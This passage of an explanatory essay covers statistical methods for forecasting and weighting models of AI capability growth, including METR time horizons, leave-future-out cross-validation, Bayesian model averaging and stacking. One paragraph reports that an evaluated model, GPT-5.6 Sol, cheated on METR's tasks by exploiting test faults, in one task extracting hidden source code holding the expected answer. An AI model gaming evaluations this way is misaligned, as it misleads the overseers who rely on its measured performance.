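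Two more errors of this kind could affect the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that if researchers consistently misjudge the length of long tasks, most of which have no human timings, METR may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggested that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data to check.

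All this makes acceleration harder to establish than it looks on a chart. Several recent AI models lying above a straight line may not be separate pieces of evidence for the quadratic, because a single error, such as overestimating the lengths of long tasks, could have raised all their results.

### Values at the edge of the suite

The newest values also contain less information than the older ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR later reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 should help measure new models, but the earlier figure remains a lower bound.

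In June, METR (2026) found a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting those runs as passes or as failures gives different time horizons, so the choice of rule could change how accurate a forecast appears.

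A forecaster has to score a lower bound differently from an exact value. Suppose one forecast of METR's time horizon is centred on 18 hours and another on 40, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. If METR could measure the horizon exactly, the first forecast's log score would be 0.66 higher at a value of 18 hours, and the second's would be higher by the same amount at 40. If METR can say only that the value is at least 16 hours, each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that range. Those probabilities are 57% for the first and 91% for the second, so the second forecast leads by 0.47, even if the true value is 18 hours.

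Treating the bound as exactly 16 hours is the opposite mistake. It puts the first forecast ahead by 0.86 even if the true value is 40 hours. When the whole record is worth about three observations, a lead of that size from one uncertain value can largely determine the weights.

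## How can a model be tested on data it has not seen?

The model that fits the data most closely may not forecast best, so analysts compare forecasting models on observations they left out of the fit. Ge and colleagues did not do this for their sigmoid because their data set was so small. The test is still possible with a small data set, but the choice of what to leave out matters a great deal. Leaving out the latest AI models tests how well a curve forecasts, while leaving out one from the middle of the record tests how well it fills a gap.

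### Filling a gap and forecasting

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each observation with a fit made without it, mostly tests how well a fit fills gaps in the record. Suppose developers release five AI models at six-month intervals, and their time horizons exactly follow the earlier example of a shrinking doubling time: 1 hour at the start, 8 hours after one year and 128 hours after two. An analyst who wrongly assumes a constant doubling time and leaves out the middle AI model estimates its time horizon at 9.9 hours, only 24% too high, because the fit uses two AI models on each side of the gap. If the analyst instead fits only the first three AI models and forecasts the fifth, the result is 62 hours, less than half the true value. Of the five leave-one-out fits, only the one without the latest AI model is a forecast, and it reaches just six months ahead.

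Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a test that only ever predicts forwards. The analyst chooses a minimum number of observations, L, and a number of steps to forecast, m. The first fit uses the first L observations, and the log score grades its forecast of the next m. The analyst then adds one observation to the fit and repeats this until the record of N observations runs out. The total score is

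Σ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − m

where the values after the bar are the ones in the fit. This is an expanding-window test graded with the log score.

To measure how far leave-one-out goes wrong, the three statisticians simulated series of 200 observations from six processes, some with a trend and some without. Leave-one-out overstated the accuracy of one-step forecasts for every process that wasn't constant, especially those with a trend, even though each fit used the correct type of model. They found the same overstatement in 98 yearly measurements of the level of Lake Huron. With at least 20 years in each fit, leave-one-out gave a log score of −88.9 and the forward test gave −93.48. The gap is only about 0.06 per forecast over 78 forecasts, but the lake's record is long and each forecast reached one year ahead, whereas AI forecasters have a short record with a steep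 trend and want to look much further ahead.

Including later points in the fit overstates the accuracy of a flexible curve more than that of a rigid one, because those points constrain a bend that the flexible curve would otherwise extrapolate. This unequal overstatement can change how the curves rank.

Refitting a Bayesian model many times can be slow, and analysts use leave-one-out partly because they can approximate it from a single fit. Bürkner and his co-authors offer a similar shortcut for the forward test, which reuses an old fit until the new data have changed the estimates too much. It needed only three refits for Lake Huron's 78 forecasts. METR's January data cover just 14 AI models, so an analyst could refit after every release without the approximation, using fewer than 14 fits per curve.

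### Leaving out one task result

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* removed one result at a time, which left the AI model's other results, up to 227 of them, to fix its ability. A simplified calculation shows how much evidence this throws away. Suppose the quadratic is right about a new AI model and the straight line puts its time horizon one doubling too low. AI models scatter around either trend with a standard deviation of one doubling, and this one's other results give its time horizon with a standard error of half a doubling. A Bayesian fit weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance, which is 1 for the trend and 4 for the results, so the trend gets a fifth of the weight. The two fits therefore place the AI model only 0.2 doublings apart. Summed over all its results, the quadratic's expected lead in log score is about

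½ × (0.2/0.5)² = 0.08

If the analyst removed all of the AI model's results and scored each curve's forecast of its time horizon, the expected lead would be

½ × 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.4

which is five times as large. More tasks make the difference bigger. If METR ran enough of them to halve the standard error, the lead from removing single results would fall to 0.03, while the lead from removing the whole AI model would rise to 0.47. Almost equal scores on this test are therefore what one would expect even from curves that disagree substantially about new AI models.

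Educational testing has the same problem, but with people instead of AI models. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) showed that leaving out single answers tests how well a model predicts more answers from the same people, while leaving out everything a person answered tests how well it predicts answers from new people. The paper recommends the second method as the default and gives two real data sets in which the choice can lead to very different conclusions. *Nuances of Information Criteria for Bayesian Psychometric Models* (Merkle, 2026) adds that leaving out single answers generally favours more complex models, because parameters tuned to particular people help to predict their other answers. It also notes that analysts usually get this version by default from Stan, the software the LessWrong author used.

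Leaving out a whole AI model is a better test of the trend, but it still tests interpolation if later AI models stay in the fit. *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models* (Liu and Rue, 2024) proposes also removing the observations that are most informative about the one being predicted. In a simple time series, these are its neighbours on both sides. For METR's series, a test on GPT-5.2 would have to remove at least its relatives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex as well. Liu and Rue describe this kind of test as between interpolation and forecasting. To test a forecast, the analyst has to remove the AI model and all later ones.

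### When ordinary cross-validation is enough

Ordinary K-fold cross-validation divides the observations into K groups, usually at random, and leaves out each group in turn. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that it works for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from the values before it, as in

y(t) = a + φ·y(t − 1) + e(t)

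Bergmeir and colleagues require the errors e to be uncorrelated. The error in one observation then doesn't help predict the error in another, so including later observations in the fit doesn't leak information about the held-out one. *Cross-validation for time series* (R-bloggers, 2016), which introduces software for the method, applies it to any model whose predictors are earlier values of the series, including many machine-learning methods.

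The curves for AI capability mostly use the date as their predictor and probably have autocorrelated errors, so this result doesn't cover them. An analyst could rewrite a curve with a constant doubling time as an autoregression, in which each frontier AI model's log time horizon equals the previous model's plus a fixed gain. But releases come at uneven intervals, so the gain would have to depend on the time between them, and if the doubling time changed, the autoregression would need the date as a predictor again. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, an empirical comparison of the main options, reports that researchers have not agreed on the best test for dependent data.

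### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published an expanding-window test of whether AI progress had accelerated. The test used four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon on a log scale, Epoch's index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which gives AI models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves: the three already described (separate lines for reasoning and other models, the broken line and the logarithmic curve), a single straight line, and four curves that accelerate faster, the last of them a hyperbola.

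The first fit used at least four or five AI models. Epoch scored each curve on later data, added one observation to the fit, and repeated this. The score was the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical miss and gives extra weight to large ones. Epoch calculated it for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance, as a compromise between forecasting usefully far ahead and having only a short record to test on. Choosing in advance is good practice, because analysts who chose among the five lead times after seeing the results could pick the one that favoured the curve they preferred. But some points within six months are only weeks away, so the average lead time is nearer three months than six.

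Two separate lines did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other AI models. On each measure several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. On WeirdML V2 a single straight line did best, but that index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to show a break clearly. The three measures that accelerated cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly.

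The results held up across four versions of the data. One used only record-setting AI models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either by carrying the record forward or by drawing a line between records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

There are far fewer separate tests than fits. For METR's series, the first fit stopped in January 2024, and the 27 months from then until the study contain four six-month windows that don't overlap. The ECI and the mathematics index started later and have three each, and WeirdML V2 has two. Bürkner and his co-authors similarly recommend using only every mth forecast when estimating the uncertainty in a score for forecasts m steps ahead. Even if two curves forecast equally well, a given one of them will win all four of METR's windows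 by luck one time in 16.

The comparison also gives the separate lines the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in the second half of 2024, so nobody fitting curves in January of that year had a reason to plan a second line. A straight line needs at least two points, so the line for reasoning models could not produce forecasts until about the end of 2024. The rest of the record leaves only about two separate windows for testing it. Epoch's result is good evidence that progress changed when reasoning models arrived, but much weaker evidence that progress will keep following the new line.

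The scores may also reflect information from the future. Epoch estimates all ECI scores together, so later results can shift the scores of earlier AI models. A forecaster in 2024 would have seen slightly different scores, though this probably matters less than the choice of curves.

The test is also biased in the other direction. A power law in Epoch's form has four parameters, so it can pass close to most sets of four or five points and then give wild forecasts. Its early errors show how badly it does with five points, but a forecaster fitting it today has more. Epoch also constrained all five accelerating curves not to slow down and included no curve with a ceiling. Only the broken line or the separate lines could have picked up a slowdown, so the study is a fair test of acceleration against steady growth but provides little evidence about a plateau.

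### What "best-performing" means

For each measure, Epoch reported an overall winner, the curve with the lowest six-month error, and a set of "best-performing" curves. It built the set by using leave-one-out differently, repeating the ranking with one observation removed each time. For the daily data, it removed consecutive blocks of 10% instead. A curve joined the set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

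Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and says it is neither a formal statistical test nor a source of rigorous confidence intervals. The 5% threshold is a share of the reruns, not a conventional significance level. With 20 or fewer observations, a single rerun is at least 5% of the total, so a curve joins the set if it wins even once.

Despite that low bar, the set can be too small. In the earlier example, the quadratic led the straight line by an average of 0.2 over twelve releases, a lead that could easily be luck given the autocorrelation. Removing one release typically changes the average lead by about 0.04, so the quadratic stays ahead whichever release is removed, and the straight line stays out of the set. Epoch's reruns may change the ranking more often, because removing a release can also change the fitted curves. Removing blocks should help with similarity between neighbouring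 days, but 10% of a two-year record is less than three months.

A forecaster can use the set as a list of curves that did about as well as the winner. Giving the curves outside it no weight would be a mistake.

### Six methods and a forecast that came due

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested trend models and compute-scaling models against each other, then published forecasts whose outcomes are now known. They predicted benchmark scores from either release date or training compute, and adjusted the compute for AI models trained on more data than their size called for. They tried three ways of predicting scores from each input, which gave six methods.

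The direct route fits an S-curve from the date or the computation straight to the score. The other two first predict a general measure of capability, z, with a straight line through the frontier AI models, and then convert z to a score:

z = cx + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gz + k)))

Here x is the date or the logarithm of computation, and z is either an Elo rating or the first principal component. The Elo rating comes from people choosing between two AI models' answers on the Chatbot Arena website. The first principal component is the single number that best summarises an AI model's results across many benchmarks. The S-curve uses every AI model in the data, not just the frontier ones, so it has more points to fit.

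They tested the methods on 38 AI models and six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge. They sorted the AI models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. This gave three splits. When they tested the general measures, they recalculated the principal component at each split from the data available by then and left out the benchmark that they were predicting, which avoids the kind of leak in the ECI. The errors for frontier AI models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score, were:

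| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The date predicted better than computation on both two-step routes and slightly worse on the direct one, which is weak evidence against compute-scaling models. In a separate test on all the AI models, frontier or not, an S-curve from computation had an error of 0.102 and one from the date had 0.146. Small AI models come out all the time, so the date is a poor guide to a typical AI model but a better guide to the best one. The researchers warn that there were few frontier AI models to score and that some of the test periods lasted only two months. An error of 0.197 could come from one or two bad misses.

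For their real forecasts they used the date and the Elo rating, the second-best method, because developers no longer publish the training computation of most frontier AI models and many models lack the scores needed for the principal component. They forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026, about eleven months ahead. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects, and Cybench has tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

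How well a model does on such tasks depends on its tools and instructions. With the researchers' simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public setup reached 62.2% with the same model. They therefore made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, 54% with simple setups and 87% with the best ones. For RE-Bench they had results only from METR, which had put little work into the setup.

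Epoch AI later reviewed the outcomes alongside an AI Digest survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, forecast the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 points too high, well within the 9.5-point error from the backtest. The S-curve's upper limit was 100%, meaning that AI models could eventually solve every problem. But Epoch found that all the AI models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve every problem that any of them had solved to reach even 87%.

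The other two forecasts were too low, Cybench by 16 points and RE-Bench by 0.40. Pimpale and colleagues had expected AI to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, and it did so about a year earlier. That date falls inside their 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033, but an interval of nearly eight years is a weak test of the forecast. The RE-Bench result isn't quite comparable with the forecast, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and a better setup may explain part of the gap.

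The researchers fitted almost everything to AI models that predated reasoning models, and warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too conservative. No test on that earlier data could have revealed the change, however carefully they had kept the later data out of the fit. Survey respondents could take the change into account, and those who gave high forecasts for RE-Bench tended to argue that its tasks would suit reasoning models.

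The two sets of forecasts erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks, so averaging them would not have beaten the better one on any of them. The Epoch study and the Pimpale backtest rank methods by the size of their errors but do not assign weights. To weight the methods, a forecaster also needs to know how correlated their errors are. Suppose two methods have typical errors of 0.082 and 0.095, like the best two in the backtest. If their errors are independent, the more accurate method should get about 57% of the weight, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it should get all of it.

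## How do stacking and other data-based methods set the weights?

The 57% in that example comes from the oldest way of setting weights from data. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each by its past errors. They concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Later methods score whole predictive distributions instead of single numbers. All of these methods work best with forecasts of outcomes that the models were not fitted to, which an expanding-window test can supply.

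### Weights from the size of past errors

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If one forecast gets weight w and the other 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is a U-shaped curve in w, so the best weight is where its slope is zero:

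2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the two forecasts have typical errors of 0.082 and 0.095 and those errors are uncorrelated, w is 0.57 and the combined forecast has a typical error of 0.0621. Equal weights would give 0.0627, so nearly all the gain comes from simply averaging the two forecasts.

When ρ is 0.9, the formula gives w = 1.17, which means a weight of −0.17 on the less accurate forecast. The weight is negative whenever ρ is greater than σ₁/σ₂, here 0.86, because the less accurate forecast then tends to repeat the other's errors in magnified form, and subtracting a little of it cancels some of them. Ruling out negative weights sets w to 1 and raises the error only from 0.0817 to 0.0820.

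The formula assumes that the forecasts are unbiased and that future errors will behave like past ones. A straight line fitted to an accelerating series breaks the first assumption, because its forecasts are consistently too low. With five forecasting models, the forecaster also has to estimate five variances and ten correlations. A simpler version ignores the correlations and makes each weight proportional to 1/σ². Both versions use only the centre of each forecast, so they don't penalise a model whose intervals are far too narrow.

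### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging does take the whole distribution into account. It mixes the forecasts in a linear pool and weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the record:

weight of model M ∝ prior probability of M × p(y₁, …, yₙ | M)

The last term is the marginal likelihood, the density that M gave to the entire record, averaged over the prior for its parameters. By the rules of conditional probability, it is a product:

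p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = p(y₁ | M) × p(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

Each factor of the marginal likelihood is a forecast of one observation from the observations before it. Geweke and Amisano (2009) point out in *Optimal Prediction Pools* that the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore the model's total log score for one-step forecasts. Bayesian model averaging amounts to an expanding-window test that starts with no data.

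If two models start with equal prior probabilities and one leads by an average of d per observation in log score, the ratio of their weights after n observations is e^(nd). In the earlier example, the quadratic led the straight line by an average of 0.2 over twelve releases, so the ratio is 11 to 1 and the quadratic gets 92% of the weight. If it kept that average lead for another twelve releases, it would get more than 99%.

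The model with the better average score would end up with all the weight even if both models were badly wrong. The method assumes that one of the listed models is true, and if so, it makes sense to become more certain which one it is.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The log score of the candidate centred on 3 is higher than that of the one centred on 4 by an average of 0.1 per observation. After 100 observations, the first typically has about 22,000 times the weight of the second, although the true mean lies between theirs and a mixture of the two would forecast better than either.

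The weights also depend heavily on the priors for the parameters. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Priors with standard deviations of 10 and 100 are both almost flat over that range, but switching from the first to the second divides the model's marginal likelihood by about 10. The drop comes from the first few factors in the product, which are forecasts made before the data have narrowed the parameter's range. According to Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, this sensitivity doesn't go away as the sample grows. Making the prior for the quadratic's bend ten times wider would nearly erase the quadratic's 11-to-1 lead over the straight line, and nobody has a well-founded prior for that bend.

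The list of models matters too. When Yao and colleagues added extra copies of the candidate centred on 4, Bayesian model averaging gave that candidate more weight and forecast worse. A forecaster who gives equal prior probabilities to a straight line, a quadratic and a hyperbola puts two thirds of the prior weight on acceleration.

Steel still prefers the method for economics, partly because it follows directly from the laws of probability. It gives the best log score on average when the priors correctly describe how often each model and each parameter value occurs. For AI capability, there is no population of past cases from which to learn these frequencies.

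### Pseudo-Bayesian weights

A forecaster can avoid most of the dependence on parameter priors by replacing the marginal likelihood with a total log score on held-out data, S. The weight of model k is then

w_k = e^(S_k) / (e^(S_1) + … + e^(S_K))

This is pseudo-Bayesian model averaging. The closely related Akaike weight uses the model's log-likelihood on the data it was fitted to, minus one for each parameter. Both methods aim to reward prediction instead of fit, but they still exponentiate a total, so small average differences become large ratios when there are many observations. This is how the nearly equal curves in the LessWrong post would get weights as lopsided as 400 to 1.

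Yao and colleagues propose a correction for luck in the scores. It gives the observations random weights, recalculates the model weights, repeats this many times and averages the results. In the example with twelve releases, where the differences in log score had a standard deviation of 0.4, this lowers the quadratic's weight from 92% to about 86%. The correction treats the observations as independent. If the twelve carry only as much information as three independent observations, the same reasoning gives about 77%.

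Barigou, Goffard and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation*, compared these methods on death rates for men aged 50 to 90 in France, Britain, the United States and Japan. They fitted five models to data from 1979 to 1998 and set the stacking and pseudo-Bayesian weights by how well the models predicted the next ten years. For Japan, Bayesian model averaging put all the weight on one model and the pseudo-Bayesian method put all of it on another. Shortening the fitting period changed the model that Bayesian model averaging chose in three of the four countries. Both results are signs that the weights were falsely near-certain. Stacking spread Japan's weight over three models, at 46%, 37% and 17%. Both held-out methods forecast better overall than Bayesian model averaging in this study.

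### Stacking

Stacking doesn't ask which model is true. It looks for the mixture that would have forecast best, by choosing the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σ log( w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_K p_K(yᵢ) ), with every weight at least 0 and all of them summing to 1

where p_k(yᵢ) is the density that model k gave to observation i when that observation was held out. Bayesian model averaging scores each model separately and then compares the totals. Stacking scores the mixture itself, so a model earns weight by doing well where the others do badly.

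Statisticians first used stacking in the 1990s to combine point forecasts by minimising squared error. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole distributions. In their example, many sets of weights on the eight candidates give a mean of 3.4, including 66% on the candidate centred on 1 and 34% on the one centred on 8. That mixture has the right mean but gives very little probability to values near 3.4, so optimising the log score rules it out.

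For time series, Geweke and Amisano had already maximised the same quantity, using forecast densities based only on earlier data. Bürkner and colleagues list this kind of stacking as one use of their shortcut for the forward test.

The mixture with the best log score can leave out the best single model. In an example from Geweke and Amisano, one model gives a density of 0.4 to each of two outcomes. Another gives 0.1 and then 1.0, and a third gives 1.0 and then 0.1. The first model has the best total log score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But mixing the other two equally gives 0.55 both times, for a total of −1.20, and giving the first model any weight would lower that total.

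Geweke and Amisano also tested this on real data, with six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index over 7,324 trading days. The best model led the runner-up by 19 points of log score, or odds of nearly 180 million to 1. The best pool combined three models, including these two. It gave the runner-up the smallest weight, yet removing the runner-up lowered the score more than removing either of the others. When they recalculated the weights every day from past data alone, the pool beat the best single model by 48 points. An equal-weighted pool of the three models scored 2 points higher still, but they had chosen those three with hindsight.

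### Four observations

The weights are easy to calculate by hand for two models and a few observations. Suppose models A and B gave these densities to four outcomes:

| Observation | Model A | Model B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.072 for A and 0.036 for B. With equal priors, the product rule behind Bayesian and pseudo-Bayesian weights gives A a weight of 0.072/0.108 = 0.67.

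For stacking, let w be the weight on A, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two densities for observation i. The slope of the total log score is

f′(w) = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (w aᵢ + (1 − w) bᵢ)

The slope never increases as w rises, so the total has a single peak. If the slope reaches zero somewhere between 0 and 1, that is the stacking weight. If it is still positive at w = 1, the score would keep rising beyond the allowed range, and the weight stops at 1. Here

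f′(1) = 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.50 − 0.67 = 0.13

which is positive, so A gets all the weight. Geweke and Amisano give an equivalent test: A gets all the weight when the average of the last column is 1 or less, and here the average is 0.97.

Without the first observation, the ratios average 1.12, so A no longer gets all the weight. The slope falls from 0.43 at w = 0 to −0.37 at w = 1 and crosses zero at w = 0.48, where the three terms are −0.18, 0.68 and −0.50.

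| Weight on A | All four observations | Last three only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product rule | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Stacking | 1.00 | 0.48 |

A single observation, on which A's density was twice B's, moved the stacking weight by half its possible range and the product rule's weight by a sixth. Yet the choice of weight hardly affects the score. Over all four observations, the total log score is −2.63 for stacking and −2.82 for equal weights, a difference of 0.05 per observation.

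### Why few points push the weight to zero or one

When two models give similar densities to every observation, the total log score is almost linear in w, so it usually peaks at w = 0 or w = 1. The slope is proportional to the gaps between the densities, but the curvature that could produce a peak in between is proportional to the squares of those gaps, so small gaps leave hardly any curvature.

AI trend models are in this situation at short lead times. In the earlier example, the forecasts from a constant and a shrinking doubling time differed by at most 8%, or 0.11 doublings, in the first year. Suppose the gap is always that large, the truth lies midway between the forecasts, and outcomes scatter around it with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best weight is then one half. But with twelve independent observations, the estimated weight would have a standard error of about 2.6 if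 it were not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Because stacking imposes that limit, it would give all the weight to one model, chosen by chance, about 85% of the time.

The product rule is much steadier here. The same twelve observations would typically change the log of the weight ratio by about 0.4 in either direction, which gives weights between 0.4 and 0.6. With thousands of observations, stacking is steadier, settling on a mixture while the product rule goes to an extreme. Yao and colleagues saw part of this pattern in their simulations, where stacking beat Bayesian model averaging on the eight candidates except at extremely small sample sizes.

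### What the large-sample guarantee requires

The case for stacking rests on a large-sample result. As the number of observations grows, the average held-out log score of any mixture approaches its expected score on new data, so the weights that were best on the record approach the best weights for the future. This holds even if none of the models is true.

Stacking requires a long record. Yao and colleagues compared leave-one-out scores with scores on new data and found poor agreement when the sample had fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule, a quadratic with three coefficients needs at least 15 observations and the four-parameter saturating curve needs at least 20.

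Stacking one-step forecasts of a time series also requires the record to be ergodic, meaning that averages over a long enough stretch of it settle at values that continue to hold later (Yao 2019, *Bayesian Aggregation*). The time horizon can keep rising without violating this condition, provided the models' scores stay stable. But if progress is accelerating, a straight line falls further behind over time, and its weight from 2024 would be too high in 2026. A structural break, such as the arrival of reasoning models, causes the same problem suddenly, and more data from before the break wouldn't help.

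Even when these conditions hold, stacking is guaranteed only to find the best mixture of the models on the list. Geweke and Amisano simulated a series that tends to stay near 1 or near −1, and combined two models that each included only one of those levels. Either model alone had an expected log score of −1.974, the best mixture had −1.866, and the true process had −1.419, so the mixture closed only about a fifth of the gap to the true process.

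### Weights that change over time

The simplest way to let weights change is to solve the stacking problem again whenever new data arrive. Geweke and Amisano did this for each trading day and reported that the weights fluctuated violently at the start. In the example, if the record began at the second observation, the weight on A would swing from 0 after one observation to 1.00 after two and 0.48 after three.

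Presicce and Banerjee (2026), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, use a similar scheme for satellite measurements of the Earth. At each date τ, they choose the weights that maximise

(1/(τ − 1)) Σ log( Σ wⱼ p(yₜ₊₁ | data up to t, model j) ), for t from 1 to τ − 1

The method sets the weights separately for each location, and the models it combines are copies of one spatial model with different fixed settings. It suits long streams of data from many places. Every past forecast counts equally, so the weights respond more slowly as the record grows and would be slow to adjust after a structural break.

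Giving old scores less weight makes the stacking weights respond faster to recent performance. If each score in the four-observation example counts half as much as the next, the stacking weight on A falls from 1.00 to 0.27, because B did better on the latest observation. But four observations discounted this way carry only about as much information as 2.6 equally weighted ones.

Other methods make the weights depend on conditions rather than on time. In *Local Prediction Pools* (2021), a decision maker picks variables that might affect how well each forecaster does, estimates each forecaster's log score under conditions like the present ones, and sets the weights from those estimates. An AI forecaster might choose the growth of training computation, on the theory that compute-scaling models do better when spending changes quickly. The approach needs past periods that resemble the present.

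Hierarchical stacking, which Yao describes, is a compromise between one set of weights for all conditions and a separate set for each. It gives every condition j and model k a number αⱼₖ and sets

wⱼₖ = e^(αⱼₖ) / (e^(αⱼ₁) + … + e^(αⱼ_K))

The numbers for each model share a common prior, with a spread estimated from the data. If the spread is zero, every condition has the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. If the spread is large, each condition has its own weights. A condition with few observations borrows information from the others, which steadies its weights. Yao cites an election forecast in which the weights changed over the course of the polling.

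Bayesian predictive synthesis does more than average the models' forecasts. It treats them as uncertain inputs to a further model, which can be fitted to correct for a forecast that is usually too low or for errors that two forecasts share. This could help when forecasts miss together, as Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts and the survey did on Cybench and RE-Bench. But the further model has its own parameters, and two shared misses are very little evidence for estimating a bias.

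## Can those weights be estimated from a record this short?

Bates and Granger's formula gives the best weights when the forecaster knows how large each model's errors are and how closely they correlate. Forecasters of AI capability have to estimate both from a handful of past errors, so their weights will be somewhat wrong. Estimated weights beat equal weights only if the accuracy gained from ideal weights is greater than the accuracy lost to this estimation error. At a lead time of six months, METR's record up to April 2026 contains about four separate errors per model, which is usually too few for estimated weights to do better.

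### The cost of estimating one weight

Suppose two models forecast METR's time horizon six months ahead. Their errors have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 doublings and a correlation of 0.8. If the first model gets weight w, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

0.997 + 0.52(w − 0.92)²

The best weight is 0.92, which gives a squared error of 0.997. Equal weights give 1.090, so knowing the best weight would cut the error by 0.093, or about 9%.

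To see what it costs to estimate w, call the two errors e₁ and e₂, and let g = e₂ − e₁ be the gap between them. The combined error is e₂ − wg. Choosing the w that would have minimised the past squared errors is therefore an ordinary regression of e₂ on g, and the estimate misses the best weight by

Σgu / Σg²

where u is the combined error at the best weight and the sums run over n past forecasts. If the errors are Gaussian and independent over time, the miss has variance s/Σg², where s is the variance of u, here 0.997. Multiplying by the variance of g gives the squared error that the miss adds to a new forecast. On average this is s/(n − 2), because the reciprocal of a sum of n squared standard normal values averages 1/(n − 2). For K models the added error is

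s(K − 1)/(n − K)

With two models and four past errors, estimating the weight adds 0.50 to the expected squared error, measured in units where the best weight gives 1. The total of about 1.50 is worse than the error from equal weights, and also worse than the 1.44 from relying entirely on the less accurate model. The estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.98, while equal weights are only 0.42 away from the best weight.

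With about 13 independent forecast errors, the loss from estimating the weights falls to 0.093, the most that better weights could gain. Thirteen consecutive six-month windows starting in January 2024, when Epoch's first fit to METR's series stopped, would end in mid-2030. Forecasts one year ahead would take twice as long.

More models make the problem much worse. The table shows the added error as a percentage of s, the lowest squared error the models could achieve in combination.

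| Models | 4 past errors | 12 past errors | 24 past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 200% | 25%* | 10% |
| 5 | No finite average | 57% | 21% |
| 8 | Weights undetermined | 175% | 44% |

*Rounded up from 22%.

Epoch's study is an example of the bottom row, since it compared eight curves and METR's series gave it four separate six-month windows. Because the eight weights must sum to one, seven can be chosen freely, but the four past outcomes give only four equations. Infinitely many sets of weights would have reproduced all four outcomes, but they would give different forecasts for the next one.

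### Keeping the weights between 0 and 1

Stacking limits every weight to between 0 and 1, which removes the most extreme estimates. In the example with two models and four errors, setting estimates above 1 to 1 and negative estimates to 0 lowers the average squared error from 1.50 to 1.10, nearly as low as with equal weights. It also lowers the break-even point from 13 errors to about 5.

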